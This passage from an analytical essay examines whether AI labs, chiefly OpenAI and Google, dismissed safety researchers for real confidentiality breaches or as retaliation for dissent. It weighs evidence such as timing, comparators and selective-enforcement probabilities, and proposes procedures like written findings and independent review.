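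But a company that wants a false reason has easier ones, such as too little work or poor performance. A leak allegation draws attention to the company's failure to keep a secret and makes reporters curious about what the secret was. A false allegation can also lead to a defamation claim like the one Charles Erhart won against his bank.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. The company cited a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, not a leak. She had opposed the launch of "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Altman had announced the previous October, according to TechSpot. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she denies discriminating against anyone. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and there is no public report of a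 court ruling.

For an employer, a discrimination allegation has some of the same advantages as a leak allegation. It is serious, it is a lawful ground for dismissal, and the company can decline to discuss it because it is a private matter. But an employer usually learns of discrimination from a colleague's complaint, whereas it may have to search someone's files to discover a leak. The employer also has to take the complaint seriously whatever the accused person thinks of its products. Sayidali and colleagues object that almost nobody could prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. That is probably true, but it would be just as true if OpenAI had fired her for the reason it gave.

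### Broad rules and selective investigation

Some workplace rules are so broad that ordinary behaviour breaks them. The World Socialist Web Site (2020), a partisan outlet, quotes the labour board's complaint, which described a Google rule against looking at colleagues' calendars "without a business purpose". Read literally, the rule forbids checking whether a colleague is free for lunch. The board alleged that Google adopted it to discourage staff from organising.

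Companies rarely fire people for breaking such rules, however. Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse* reports that Google dismissed 18 people over security in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020, when it had well over 100,000 employees. The document lists warnings, training and coaching as other possible responses, so Google's managers may have kept dismissal for the worst cases. But the totals would look the same if managers had sometimes picked people they disliked, because a broad rule lets them choose whom to punish without inventing a violation.

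Whom the company investigates matters as much. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 20 of them outspoken critics, and 30% of both the critics and the others have sent work messages through an unapproved app. The security team inspects only the critics' phones and finds six people who broke the rule, and the company fires them. Every accusation is true, but all six people fired are critics, and 24 colleagues who did the same thing keep their jobs because nobody checked their phones.

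The Government Accountability Project (2018), which campaigns for whistleblowers, calls such inquiries "retaliatory investigations" and argues that they regularly break the law. In a challenge brought by a Mr Sistek, a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that whistleblower protections do not cover an investigation on its own, according to Whistleblower Network News (FindLaw reproduces the opinion). A federal employee whom investigators harass and then clear may therefore have no claim.

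If the investigation leads to a punishment, how it began can matter. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, will consider whether an inquiry was a pretext for gathering evidence to use against a whistleblower, as it explained in *Kevin Schmitt v. Department of Energy*. It reaffirmed this approach in *Young v. Department of Homeland Security*, where it ordered relief for a border official who had served a 15-day suspension.

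The law firm Zuckerman Law describes on its website a similar ruling about a private company, the railway BNSF. A Labor Department appeals board sent the case back so that a judge could decide whether BNSF had carried out a routine inquiry in good faith or used it to harass the employee. A California court deciding an AI researcher's claim would not have to follow any of these rulings, though it could let a jury consider the same kind of evidence of motive.

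### Why an investigation starts and what it finds

A company can open an investigation for a good reason and then misuse the results. OpenAI's 2026 inquiry began with a press leak but, by the researchers' accounts, ended in dismissals over other things. Honest investigators often find breaches they were not looking for. But if they find the same minor breach on ten phones and managers fire only the two people who had criticised management, the original reason for the inquiry does not excuse that choice.

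A manager might order a search out of spite and discover that the critic has been selling model weights to a rival. Few people would want the company to keep employing the critic, even though it had no good reason to search.

OpenAI's reason for investigating Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 is harder to identify. The company was already worried about leaks. Since at least mid-January it had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to look into unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, and secrets had been reaching the press since the board fired Altman in November 2023. But OpenAI may also have held a grudge from that crisis, since Aschenbrenner was reportedly a close ally of Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had helped remove Altman. The job advertisement is evidence that OpenAI was looking for leakers, but not of why it investigated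 Aschenbrenner in particular.

Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru until Gebru's disputed departure in December 2020. In January 2021, Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru in a public post. Google's case against Mitchell began the same month, when she lost access to the company's network. Google said its systems had locked her out automatically, according to Fortune (2021).

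Google fired Mitchell in February. It accused her of several violations, including taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). The Guardian (2021) reported that Alex Hanna, a close colleague, said Google was running a "smear campaign" against Mitchell and Gebru. There is no public report of a court deciding who was right.

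If the system worked as Google said, the case is more likely to have started innocently than if a manager had chosen to search a critic's files, because software can apply one rule to everybody. This is weak evidence about the firing itself, since managers still had to decide whether Mitchell's conduct deserved dismissal or something milder, and she had just embarrassed the company.

### Ordinary explanations for firing a critic

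The simplest explanation is that the critic leaked something important. A company that suspects an employee of giving away a model architecture cannot be expected to keep her just because she also has strong opinions about safety. Outsiders may underrate this possibility because they hear a detailed story from the employee and almost nothing from the company. An employee who did leak is also unlikely to describe it in full.

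Critics may also break the rules more often than their colleagues. Safety researchers share drafts with nonprofits, work with outside evaluators and compare results with people at other labs, so they have more chances to say too much or use the wrong app. Suppose the security team at the lab with 100 researchers now checks everyone and finds breaches by 30% of the 20 critics and 10% of the other 80. That is six critics and eight others, so critics make up a fifth of the staff but more than two-fifths of those in breach, even though nobody singled them out.

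This explanation has some support in the OpenAI case, since Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR. But it explains a dismissal only if the company treats such breaches as firing offences. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Financial Express that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. If so, OpenAI does not normally fire people for talking to outsiders, and something else must have set these three apart, perhaps a worse breach or louder criticism.

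Other employees break a secrecy rule on purpose because they believe they owe the public more than they owe their employer. Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot system called LaMDA and became convinced that it was conscious. In June 2022 he wrote that Google had put him on paid leave in connection with AI ethics concerns he was raising internally. He then published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA.

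Google fired Lemoine the next month for breaking its employment and data security policies, according to CNN (2022). In statements CNN carried, the company said it had reviewed his claims extensively and found them "wholly unfounded", and that he had persistently broken rules about safeguarding product information despite long discussions with him. Lemoine said he was consulting lawyers, but there is no public report of a court ruling on his dismissal.

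Lemoine dissented partly by publishing the transcript, so asking whether Google punished the leak or the dissent makes little sense. One test is whether Google would have fired an engineer who published a similar transcript to show how charming LaMDA was. If so, the confidentiality rule explains the dismissal. Lemoine might still have been morally justified if he had been right about LaMDA, but very few experts thought he was.

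### What the public cases leave out

These cases are public because somebody disputed them. An employee who knows she leaked a secret usually doesn't want to publicize why she was fired. A critic whose employer made up a leak allegation may also keep quiet, perhaps because she signed a settlement or wants another job in a small industry. Nobody knows how many dismissals of either kind there are.

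Google fired 26 people on security grounds in 2019. Even if that total includes all five of the activists it fired late that year, the public knows almost nothing about the other 21 cases. They may have been theft or snooping, or some may have involved critics who never spoke up. The same is true of the people Meta fired for leaks in 2025.

The disputed cases therefore cannot show how often companies use leaks as a pretext, or that criticism raises an employee's risk of dismissal. Showing the second would require knowing how many critics kept their jobs and how many uncritical staff were fired for similar breaches. The cases also come from a few companies that reporters watch closely, and a smaller lab could fire a critic without any press coverage.

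### Why vague reasons frighten the remaining staff

If a company says it fired someone for emailing a design document to a rival, her colleagues know what to avoid. If it says only that she "mishandled sensitive information", they have to guess. They may notice that she talked to auditors, used Signal and argued with executives, and the cautious ones will stop doing all three. This can happen even if the company had a good reason for firing her, because her colleagues can respond only to what they know.

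Wang said the lesson for OpenAI's staff was "you could be next, without being told why", according to KJZZ. She later said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, The Hans India reported. The evidence for this fear comes mostly from the three researchers and the colleagues they say they have heard from. No one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, and frightened employees would be unlikely to identify themselves.

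A company cannot do much about the fear just by saying it welcomes criticism. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would say so whether or not it was true, so staff need a signal that would be hard to fake. Promoting a vocal critic might be one. Clear rules would help too, and the researchers' letter asked for them "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The arrangements OpenAI announced in November may not reassure many people. Head Topics reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said only two of the four outside evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

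Companies reply that they cannot explain a dismissal without exposing the secret or damaging the person they fired. Both concerns are real. A full account of an architecture leak, for example, might confirm to competitors that the leaked design was genuine. But a company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer a vague accusation, because a specific one is easier to prove false. In the United States a true statement is not defamatory, but the company may still have to spend years proving it is true. Aschenbrenner's case may also have taught OpenAI that giving specific reasons can backfire. He says the company told him exactly what had got him fired, and when he repeated it, OpenAI looked worse.

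A company can often name the kind of breach without giving the details. In the prediction-market case, an executive told OpenAI's staff what kind of breach it was, according to Slashdot, and the company has not published the employee's name. Naming the breach is harder once the public knows who lost their jobs, because even a general description becomes an accusation against particular people. Silence does not fully protect them either. Wang said people at OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three.

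The reply is a weaker reason for not telling the dismissed employee herself. She already knows any secret she is accused of leaking, and a company does not defame someone by writing to her alone. Balesni asked OpenAI for such a letter. Its lawyers might still have advised against sending one, because the recipient could use it in a lawsuit, and any reason left out would look like an afterthought if the company relied on it later.

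## Evidence that separates enforcement from retaliation

Ten kinds of evidence, including a letter like the one Balesni asked for, help show whether a company was enforcing a secrecy rule or punishing a critic, but each can mislead. The table shows which side the public evidence on the OpenAI dismissals favours, though much of that evidence comes from only one side. Pavel Izmailov is left out because almost nothing is known about his case.

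| Evidence | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific written reason | Unknown whether he got one | Researchers, slightly |
| Rule that was clear beforehand | Unknown | OpenAI on Signal, disputed on outside contact |
| Permission | OpenAI, slightly | Researchers |
| Treatment of comparators | Unknown | Unknown |
| Timing | Unclear | OpenAI, slightly |
| Managers' knowledge of the dissent | Aschenbrenner | Researchers |
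| How the investigation began | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Penalty in proportion to the breach | Aschenbrenner | Researchers on the known breaches, unknown on the rest |
| Consistent explanation | Unknown | Mixed |
| Independent review | None reported | None reported |

The rows do not carry equal weight, so adding them up would be a mistake. One email in which an executive explains why he wants to fire someone could outweigh all the other evidence.

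### The written reason and the rule

A dismissal letter is some evidence of enforcement if it names the document the employee shared, the person who received it and the rule she broke. She can check each claim, and the company will find it hard to switch to another reason later. But a lawyer can write a precise letter to support a pretext, and a company with a good reason may put nothing in writing on its lawyers' advice.

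Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a specific reason and identified the offending line in his notes, but it is unclear whether it did so in writing. The three researchers fired in 2026 say they received nothing in writing, and OpenAI has not publicly contradicted them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that colleagues were repeating "allegations about a shared board-level memo" that nobody had ever raised with the three. If that allegation influenced the firings, OpenAI dismissed people without hearing their answer to it, but if it was only office gossip, it is not evidence of the company's reasons.

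The claim that a firing enforced a rule is more believable if staff knew the rule beforehand, unless everyone ignored it. The lack of a written rule does not always excuse the employee, because some duties are obvious without one, such as not sending model weights to a competitor.

OpenAI has not published the rule that applied to Aschenbrenner's notes. In the 2026 case, the evidence differs by act. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal. Korbak has defended disappearing messages as good security, but that is not a claim that the company allowed them. On contact with METR, Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak could not easily have known where the limits were. But those new policies would not explain a breach in Balesni's separate work on model designs, and they have nothing to do with Wang opening an executive's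 email.

### Permission to share

An approved disclosure is not a leak, but people can easily disagree about what the approval covered. A manager who says "yes, talk to him about it" has approved a subject, but perhaps not a particular document, and may not have the authority to release the secrets in it.

Aschenbrenner's defense is that sharing notes with outsiders was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", according to Transformer, which does not mention anyone approving the notes he shared. Evidence of a common practice can show that he acted in good faith, but it is weaker than evidence of permission.

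The researchers fired in 2026 have more evidence that they had permission. OpenAI chose Korbak to work with METR, so the dispute can only be about what he told METR and how. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. The researchers' letter is more cautious about his wider project, saying that he understood senior people at OpenAI to be "supportive of this work", which they could have been without clearing every draft. The message that gave Balesni permission, if there was one, would be among the most useful documents in the case. Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox, at least at first, and OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

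### Colleagues who did the same thing

The most informative comparison is with an employee who broke the same rule but never criticised the company. If that employee kept their job, the violation alone does not explain why the critic was fired. How the company treated critics who broke no rule shows whether criticism by itself gets people fired.

The only known comparison cases from 2024 are critics who were not accused of leaking. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike, like Aschenbrenner, appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. All three had left by May 2024, but there is no report that OpenAI fired any of them, so not signing was apparently not enough to get someone fired. Their cases do not show how OpenAI would have treated a loyal employee who sent planning notes to three outsiders.

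Many critics kept their jobs in 2026. The researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the July petition for slower development, and nobody has reported a purge of those who signed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that House Democrats, in their letter to Altman, said two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. It is not known whether those two still work at OpenAI.

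OpenAI also fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, and that employee had no reported record of dissent. But betting for profit is a different offence from using the wrong messaging app, so the dismissal is a poor guide to how OpenAI would treat an uncritical employee who used Signal.

The betting case also shows how easily someone can find a false comparator. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that a financial analytics firm identified 77 suspicious positions tied to events at OpenAI, held in 60 accounts. Only one dismissal is publicly known. But the accounts were pseudonymous, and some may have belonged to outsiders or to the same person, so these figures don't show that the company spared 59 insiders.

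The best comparison is probably with the other employees whom OpenAI's security team questioned in September 2026. If some of them had also sent disappearing messages to outside researchers and kept their jobs, the three fired employees would have a much stronger case. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it also fired a few people who had never criticised it. The company has not said what happened to the others it questioned.

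OpenAI has itself complained about selective accusations. In a countersuit against Apple, it says that Apple can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of stealing trade secrets, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. OpenAI argues that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then stops them from properly separating work and personal data when they leave. Apple replies that its lawsuit concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. OpenAI's former researchers could make a similar argument to OpenAI's if many of their colleagues used personal phones and Signal for work and managers knew about it.

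### A selective-enforcement calculation

Suppose 20 people at a lab broke the same rule, and five of them were outspoken critics. The lab fired three of the 20, all critics. How surprising would this be if the lab had chosen at random?

There are 1,140 ways to choose three people out of 20, and ten ways to choose three out of the five critics. The chance of choosing only critics at random is therefore 10 in 1,140, or about 0.9%.

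If 12 of the 20 were outspoken, 220 of the 1,140 possible groups of three would contain only outspoken people, so the chance rises to about 19%. The same three dismissals are then fairly weak evidence, because most of the people who could have lost their jobs were outspoken. To use this argument against a company, one needs to know how many people broke the rule and how many of them were outspoken. Neither number is public in the OpenAI cases.

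The 0.9% is the chance of seeing this pattern if the company chose at random, which is easily mistaken for the chance that the company did choose at random. Estimating the chance that it did also requires a view of how likely deliberate targeting was before the pattern was seen. If an observer thought targeting was 10% likely, and that a company targeting critics would certainly have picked three of them, her conclusion would depend on the number of critics. With five critics among the 20, the pattern is 114 times as likely under targeting as under random choice, and her estimate should rise to about 93%. With 12 critics, it is only about five times as likely, and her estimate should rise to about 37%.

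But companies normally fire people for the worst breaches rather than at random, which can greatly weaken the inference of targeting. Suppose that five of the 20 rule-breakers were outspoken critics, and that four of the 20, including three critics, sent confidential documents to outsiders, while the other 16 only used an unapproved app. If the company fires three of those four at random, the chance that all three are critics is one in four. If the three critics were the only people who sent out documents, a company that fired people only for serious breaches would fire exactly those three, and the pattern would be no evidence of targeting.

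The seriousness of a breach can mislead in the other direction too, since managers decide which breaches count as serious and may decide after they know who committed them. Ideally, an investigator should rate how serious each breach was with the names removed.

If an observer decides which staff were "outspoken" only after learning who was fired, the fired staff will tend to look like critics, because reporters search their old posts but not those of their colleagues.

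### Timing and what managers knew

A dismissal soon after a complaint looks suspicious, but the timing alone does not prove retaliation. If an employee complains every month, a dismissal for any reason will come within a month of a complaint. A long gap does not rule out retaliation either, since a manager with a grudge can wait for an excuse.

The timing in Aschenbrenner's case is hard to interpret. OpenAI warned him over the board memo but did not fire him until months later. According to Silicon, the firing was one of the first known staff changes after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. That might mean Altman's allies now felt free to retaliate, or it might mean nothing. thezvi says that Aschenbrenner had shared the planning notes six months earlier. If OpenAI had known about them all that time, it can't have been very worried about them, but the delay has an innocent explanation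 if OpenAI discovered them only when it searched his files.

In 2026, OpenAI fired the three employees about a month after The Information's article and a week after inspecting their phones. They had been openly criticising the company for much longer. The timing therefore fits the leak inquiry better than it fits any particular complaint, although a company waiting for a chance to remove critics could have fired them at the same point.

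Managers can't punish dissent they don't know about, so the researchers must show that managers knew of theirs. This is the easiest part of their case to establish here. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's management had reprimanded him for his memo. In 2026 the company's research leaders wrote that they had "championed" the three researchers' voices (reproduced in Financial Express), so they knew the three were critics.

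Evidence that a lab knew about an employee's dissent does not prove that it punished the employee for it. OpenAI tolerated Korbak's public complaints for a time, but his managers may have minded a private objection more, such as his warning that METR would see too little. It is also not public who decided to fire the three employees. The head of safety told Korbak he was fired, but someone else may have made the decision.

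### How the investigation began

An investigation is more credible when it starts with a real leak than when it starts with a critic and then looks for a breach. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate in September 2026, which favours the company but does not explain how its security team chose whom to question. The employees who knew most about opaque model designs, and who knew Greenblatt, were natural suspects, but they had also objected most to those designs. An investigator trying to find the leaker and one trying to punish critics could therefore have questioned much the same people.

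Korbak and colleagues say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit such designs. That is a plausible argument that they were not the source, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's suspicion was insincere, since the investigators may have judged their motives differently.

In the 2024 Aschenbrenner case, it is unknown what started the inquiry. thezvi describes it as "a fishing expedition" to find a reason to fire him, but relies on Aschenbrenner's own account.

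### Whether the penalty fits the breach

When a company fires someone for something trivial, people suspect that the real reason was something else. But outsiders usually see only the part of the misconduct that the employee admits. A pattern of small breaches after repeated warnings can also justify a dismissal that looks harsh to people who know only about the last breach.

The planning date is the only sensitive item Aschenbrenner has described, and dismissal seems a severe penalty for sharing it. OpenAI also accused him of lacking candour, which could be much more serious, depending on what he said.

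The known breaches in 2026 look minor as well. OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes, and Wang's account of the email describes one. So either OpenAI did not follow its own standard or it believes something in her account is wrong or missing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a number of violations by the three. If so, the penalty may be proportionate, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what the violations were.

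### Changes in the explanation

An employer that gives one reason for a firing in the exit meeting, a second to reporters and a third in court gives people reason to suspect that none of them is true. But explanations can also grow for honest reasons, because investigators learn more or reporters ask new questions. Repeating the same explanation for months doesn't prove it is true either, since the company's lawyers may have forbidden any other wording.

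OpenAI has never given a detailed public reason for firing Aschenbrenner, so there is nothing to compare.

On 1 October, OpenAI said that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Its general accusation has stayed much the same since. This consistency favours the company a little, but the accusation is easy to maintain because it would cover almost any breach.

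The details are less consistent. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR and that "No other reasons were given", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). But OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune, as Forlini notes. Both accounts could be true if METR was only part of the reason, but then either OpenAI gave Korbak an incomplete explanation or he has repeated it incompletely.

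### Review by someone independent

A reviewer with no stake in the result could read the messages, question both sides and say whether the breach was real, without publishing any secrets. The value of the review would depend on who pays the reviewer and what evidence the reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads only the security team's file may repeat its mistakes.

Nobody has reported an independent review of any of the OpenAI dismissals. A lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner, by his account, and the company's own security investigators questioned the others. OpenAI's description of the 2026 investigation as "thorough" may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the investigation was independent.

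### How often people who report wrongdoing suffer for it

Published rates of retaliation range from a few per cent to about 80%, mostly because researchers count different things.

Surveys of employees give some of the highest estimates of retaliation. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American research and membership organisation, asks workers whether they have seen misconduct, reported it and suffered retaliation afterwards. Its 2021 *Global Business Ethics Survey* report covered more than 14,000 employees in ten countries. Among Americans who had reported misconduct, 79% said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Respondents judge for themselves what counts as retaliation, which can include being ignored by a supervisor or left out of decisions as well as losing a job. Employers probably did not become almost twice as willing to retaliate in three years, so some of the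 rise may come from the pandemic or from how people understood the question.

The 2025 benchmark report from NAVEX, which sells software for whistleblower hotlines, covers more than two million reports made to about 4,000 of its customers during 2024. A small share of the reports alleged retaliation, and the organisations upheld fewer than a quarter of those, compared with nearly half of all reports. The employers' own investigators made these decisions, so the low figure could mean that many complaints are mistaken or that companies rarely find against their own managers. Many people who suffer retaliation also have little reason to report it to the same employer.

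The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 laws. In recent years it has formally found for the employee in only a few per cent of the cases it closed. It dismissed about half, about a fifth settled, and employees withdrew many of the others. The formal findings alone understate how often employees succeed, because some settlements give them most of what they wanted, but counting every settlement as a proven case would overstate it.

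*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In an often-quoted finding, 82% of publicly named employees who had exposed a fraud said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The sample leaves out employees who stayed anonymous and those whose managers fixed the problem quietly, and both groups probably fared better.

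These numbers show that retaliation is common enough to take seriously whenever someone alleges it, but they don't give the probability that a particular dismissal was retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, and their companies fire 30 of them for reporting it and another 30 for unrelated misconduct. Only 3% of the employees who reported were fired in retaliation, but they make up half of those fired. If the companies had instead fired 270 for unrelated misconduct, they would make up a tenth, and the 3% would stay the same. A survey of everyone who reported wrongdoing therefore doesn't show which case applies.

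AI safety researchers also differ from the people in these studies because much of their criticism concerns lawful decisions, and their work gives them unusual access to secrets and unusual contact with outsiders. No published study has measured how often AI companies retaliate against safety researchers.

### Written findings for the employee

Most of the unknowns in the table exist because nobody recorded the information, or nobody outside the company has seen it. Some fairly simple procedures would change that.

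The easiest measure is to give every employee accused of a leak a written statement, and time to answer it, before the final decision. The statement would list the rule, the information, the recipient, the date, any permission the employee had claimed, and why the company thinks that permission did not apply. Korbak would have learned from such a statement which messages to METR were the problem, and the three could have answered the rumour about the board memo.

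Preparing a detailed statement of findings takes time from lawyers and investigators, and it commits a company to claims that may turn out to be wrong. The company's security team could also object that the statement would reveal how it detects leaks, or warn an accomplice. The company could leave out its methods and briefly delay the statement while it looks for an accomplice. The legal risk is harder to avoid, because a fired employee could use the statement in court. But if the findings are accurate, the statement also helps the company, since it shows what managers believed when they made the decision.

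### Independent review before a dismissal

A company could also agree not to dismiss safety staff over confidentiality until an outsider has reviewed the case. The reviewer might be a retired judge who is allowed to see the company's secrets. The reviewer would read the investigation's findings and the employee's response, check how the company had treated other employees in similar cases, and find out which concerns the employee had raised and who knew about them. Ten working days would probably be enough for most cases. During the review, the company would cut off the employee's access but continue to pay them.

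OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists "oversight and dispute resolution" among its protocols for embedded assessors from outside the company. OpenAI has not published an equivalent for employees it accuses of leaking.

The review would cost money, delay some justified dismissals and let one more person see valuable secrets. A spy whose access was suspended could still do harm during those ten days by passing on what she remembered, such as an architecture, but firing her sooner would not prevent that either.

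Other staff might reasonably ask why safety researchers should get a review that an engineer accused of the same leak does not. The best reason is that unfairly punishing a safety researcher can hide a danger to the public, which is much less likely with most engineers. But companies would then have to decide who counts as safety staff, and employees would have a reason to describe their jobs as safety work. Offering the review to anyone who had recently raised a safety concern would be fairer but more expensive, and some employees might raise one just before they expected to be fired.

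A weak review of a dismissal could be worse than none, because it would make a pretext look legitimate. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the company commissioned an investigation that cleared him to return to the board. Employees had no way to confidentially share relevant information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Colleagues of a dismissed employee would need a way to speak to the reviewer in confidence, and the company should not be able to fire the reviewer for an unwelcome finding.

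### Logged permissions for outside contact

A company could keep a log of which staff may discuss its work with which outsiders, about which subjects, through which app and until when. Balesni's claim that he had authorisation to talk to Greenblatt would then take minutes to check. The log would also help to show whether a document went further than the permission allowed.

OpenAI has moved partway towards this with its outside evaluators. It approves in advance which researchers Transluce may speak to, according to Mother Jones, and Apollo has a similar list.

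Delay is the main drawback. Mother Jones reports that METR's team spent a total of only six days on site during the Hugging Face inquiry. If each new permission had taken two days, Korbak would have spent much of that time waiting. A standing permission like the one Anthropic's staff have for METR would avoid most of the delay, and the company would need to log only the exceptions.

The more serious objection is that managers would see from the log who is talking to evaluators. They could then refuse permission to critics or work out who had complained. Sydney Von Arx, the safety researcher who criticised OpenAI's arrangements, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators "find your blind spots", according to Head Topics. Those interviews will be less useful if managers allow only people they trust to give them.

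Employees therefore also need a way to report a danger to an evaluator without asking a manager first. The evaluator could keep its own sealed record of these conversations and open it only in a dispute. Without that record, an employee accused of saying too much would again have only her own account as evidence, though a company that already fears leaks might not want an outsider to hold it.
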